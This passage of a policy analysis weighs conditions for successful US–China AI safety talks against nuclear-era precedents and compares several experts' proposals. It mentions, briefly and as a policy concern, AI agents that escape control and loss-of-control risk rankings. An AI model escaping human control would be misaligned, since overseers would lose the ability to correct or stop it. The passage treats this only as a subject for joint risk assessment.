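These cases, along with a few other US–China agreements, can be used to check six conditions that people often propose for successful engagement. There are too few cases to prove that a condition is necessary, but they can show that agreement is possible without it or that it isn't enough.

**A counterpart with authority.** The 1988 experiment supports this condition, since only a government could let foreign scientists bury a cable next to a nuclear bomb. The chemical workshops also had powerful official backing. A vice minister from China's industry ministry spoke at each, and the one who spoke in Shanghai made three recommendations on using AI to support the treaty, according to MLex's *China urges global exchanges on emerging tech to bolster chemical weapons convention* (2025).

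The 2024 Geneva talks are a less useful example because accounts of them conflict. McGuire and the Carnegie Endowment say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats or foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society instead blames a lack of technical expertise. China's delegation also included regulators, so a lack of authority can't be the whole explanation.

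Authority wasn't enough in 2023. Kimmel recalls that during the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger they share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. This explanation makes the case stronger evidence than an association alone, because it gives a reason for the cooperation.

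Kimmel also polled seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety about 12 possible topics. CBRN threats, biosecurity controls, non-state actors and nuclear risk scored highest on value and feasibility combined. The former officials gave a better than even chance of progress only to nuclear risk and to using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The poll measures the opinions of a small group drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts.

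The 2015 US–China pledge not to support hacking for commercial gain suggests that keeping the subject narrow is not enough. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable because it depended on each government's intent, and neither trusted the other to judge intent.

**Both sides had an equal say over methods in the 1988 experiment.** Each used its preferred instrument on the other's territory, and the final rules included both methods. With the permissive action links, by contrast, Americans designed the devices and decided what to share. Equal say probably matters more when one side may use the measurements to accuse the other of breaking a promise, as with the 150-kiloton limit, than when one side shares a safety device, which carries no such threat.

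**Reproducible evidence.** The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit also supports this condition, because for years the two governments had a number but no agreed way to apply it. Lima is a counterexample, but it doesn't require anyone to measure anything, while a limit on how well a model can write exploits would depend entirely on measurement. The 150-kiloton dispute is therefore the better guide for frontier models. The 1958 conference shows that scientists who agree at one meeting may have to revise their findings when new data arrive.

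**Continuity across changes of government.** The Geneva channel lapsed when the US presidency changed. A former Biden administration official says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the new administration at first dismissed AI safety entirely, which makes the change of government a likely cause. But a change of government does not explain the end of the laboratory exchanges, which began and ended under the same American president. The 150-kiloton treaty entered into force only after several changes of president, so a written agreement may survive long enough for a later government to take it up.

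**Separation from trade disputes.** The Cox committee began with satellite exports and moved on to nuclear espionage, which shows how a dispute over technology trade can spread to scientific contact. But China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the US–China AI talks of September 2026 took place during trade consultations, and those talks still led to the incident channel. Bessent's November speech covered both AI testing and mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

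A trade channel can evidently bring AI onto the agenda while trade talks are going well, but it hasn't yet been shown to protect the AI talks in a serious trade dispute. Holding the AI talks separately wouldn't protect them from every political dispute either. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate and military talks that had little to do with trade.

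### Three Chinese proposals and an American one

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua would start with misuse by non-state actors, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons. She suggests that the US and Chinese governments identify kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For malfunctioning models, she wants a joint technical group to meet regularly and discuss evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reports. She thinks the effects of AI on children, jobs and education may be the easiest subject politically, though discussing them would add little to frontier AI risk assessment. She also acknowledges that Beijing hasn't published a clear agenda, which leaves Washington to set much of the shared one.

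Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would build on Lima by bringing in other nuclear powers and adding detailed working procedures for assessing and controlling the risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The procedures would address Lima's main weakness, which is that nobody has said what human control requires in practice. Outside the military field, he proposes that the two countries assess cross-border dangers such as AI agents that escape control.

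Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more concerned with the terms on which China takes part. She sets three principles: reciprocity, a limited scope and openness to developing countries. Her fairly broad list of suitable subjects includes AI-enabled fraud, cyberattacks and loss of control. The 1988 experiment supports reciprocity well but doesn't support openness to developing countries, because the two governments with the test sites agreed on the measurements between themselves.

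McGuire agrees with Xiao that dangerous models in the hands of non-state actors are a shared problem, but they disagree about what should happen outside the talks. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. McGuire wants to combine safety-only talks with "maximum pressure" through much tighter chip controls. He estimates that tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then negotiate because it feared American models, and comply because it feared detection and reprisal.

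The nuclear record gives this theory little support. China has long had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and Kimmel observes that it appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. It might react the same way to a wider gap in AI. McGuire also wants to keep export controls off the agenda while tightening them, but Chinese officials would be very unlikely to ignore them just because the Americans refused to discuss them.

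McGuire has a stronger case when he doubts that friendly talks alone would lead China to accept limits on its models. The dialogue and incident channel agreed since he wrote don't restrict any model. The former official who spoke to ChinaTalk thought Beijing had accepted the original talks partly because it saw little downside, so its willingness to attend is weak evidence that it has changed its mind.

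Kimmel's own proposal is closer to Xiao's. He would begin with a working group on CBRN threats that exchanges information each side loses little by sharing, and would publicly ask companies and scientists what the governments should discuss. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the talks should lay the groundwork for a common understanding instead of negotiating specific outcomes. That is a sensible way to start, but without a specific outcome, it would be hard to tell whether the officials had come to understand each other or had only been polite.

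### What result would show a real change?

Officials can change their wording just to make a meeting look successful. A more convincing sign of a common understanding is an institution changing a decision after seeing evidence it didn't expect, particularly if the new decision requires it to give something up.

A Chinese and a foreign institute could set up such a test themselves. Before testing an open-weight model together, each would write down what result would make it raise the model's risk rating and what precaution it would then recommend. If the test produced those results, both would publish the higher rating. It would be decisive if CAC then cited the joint result to delay the company's next release or require stronger safeguards, or if American officials restricted an American model because of something Chinese testers had found.

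Governments have reasons besides safety to restrict models, so it matters whether a restriction cites a joint test. China's draft export controls, for example, might keep dangerous weights in the country, but they would also protect Chinese technology from competitors. It would be much harder to attribute a decision to such motives if it hurt a leading national company and openly relied on a test run with a rival.

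A smaller sign would be if CAICT raised its medium-low ranking for loss of control and cited a shared test as the reason. Another would be if one government reported an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies through the incident channel, and the other treated it as an accident. There was no public example of either by early December 2026.
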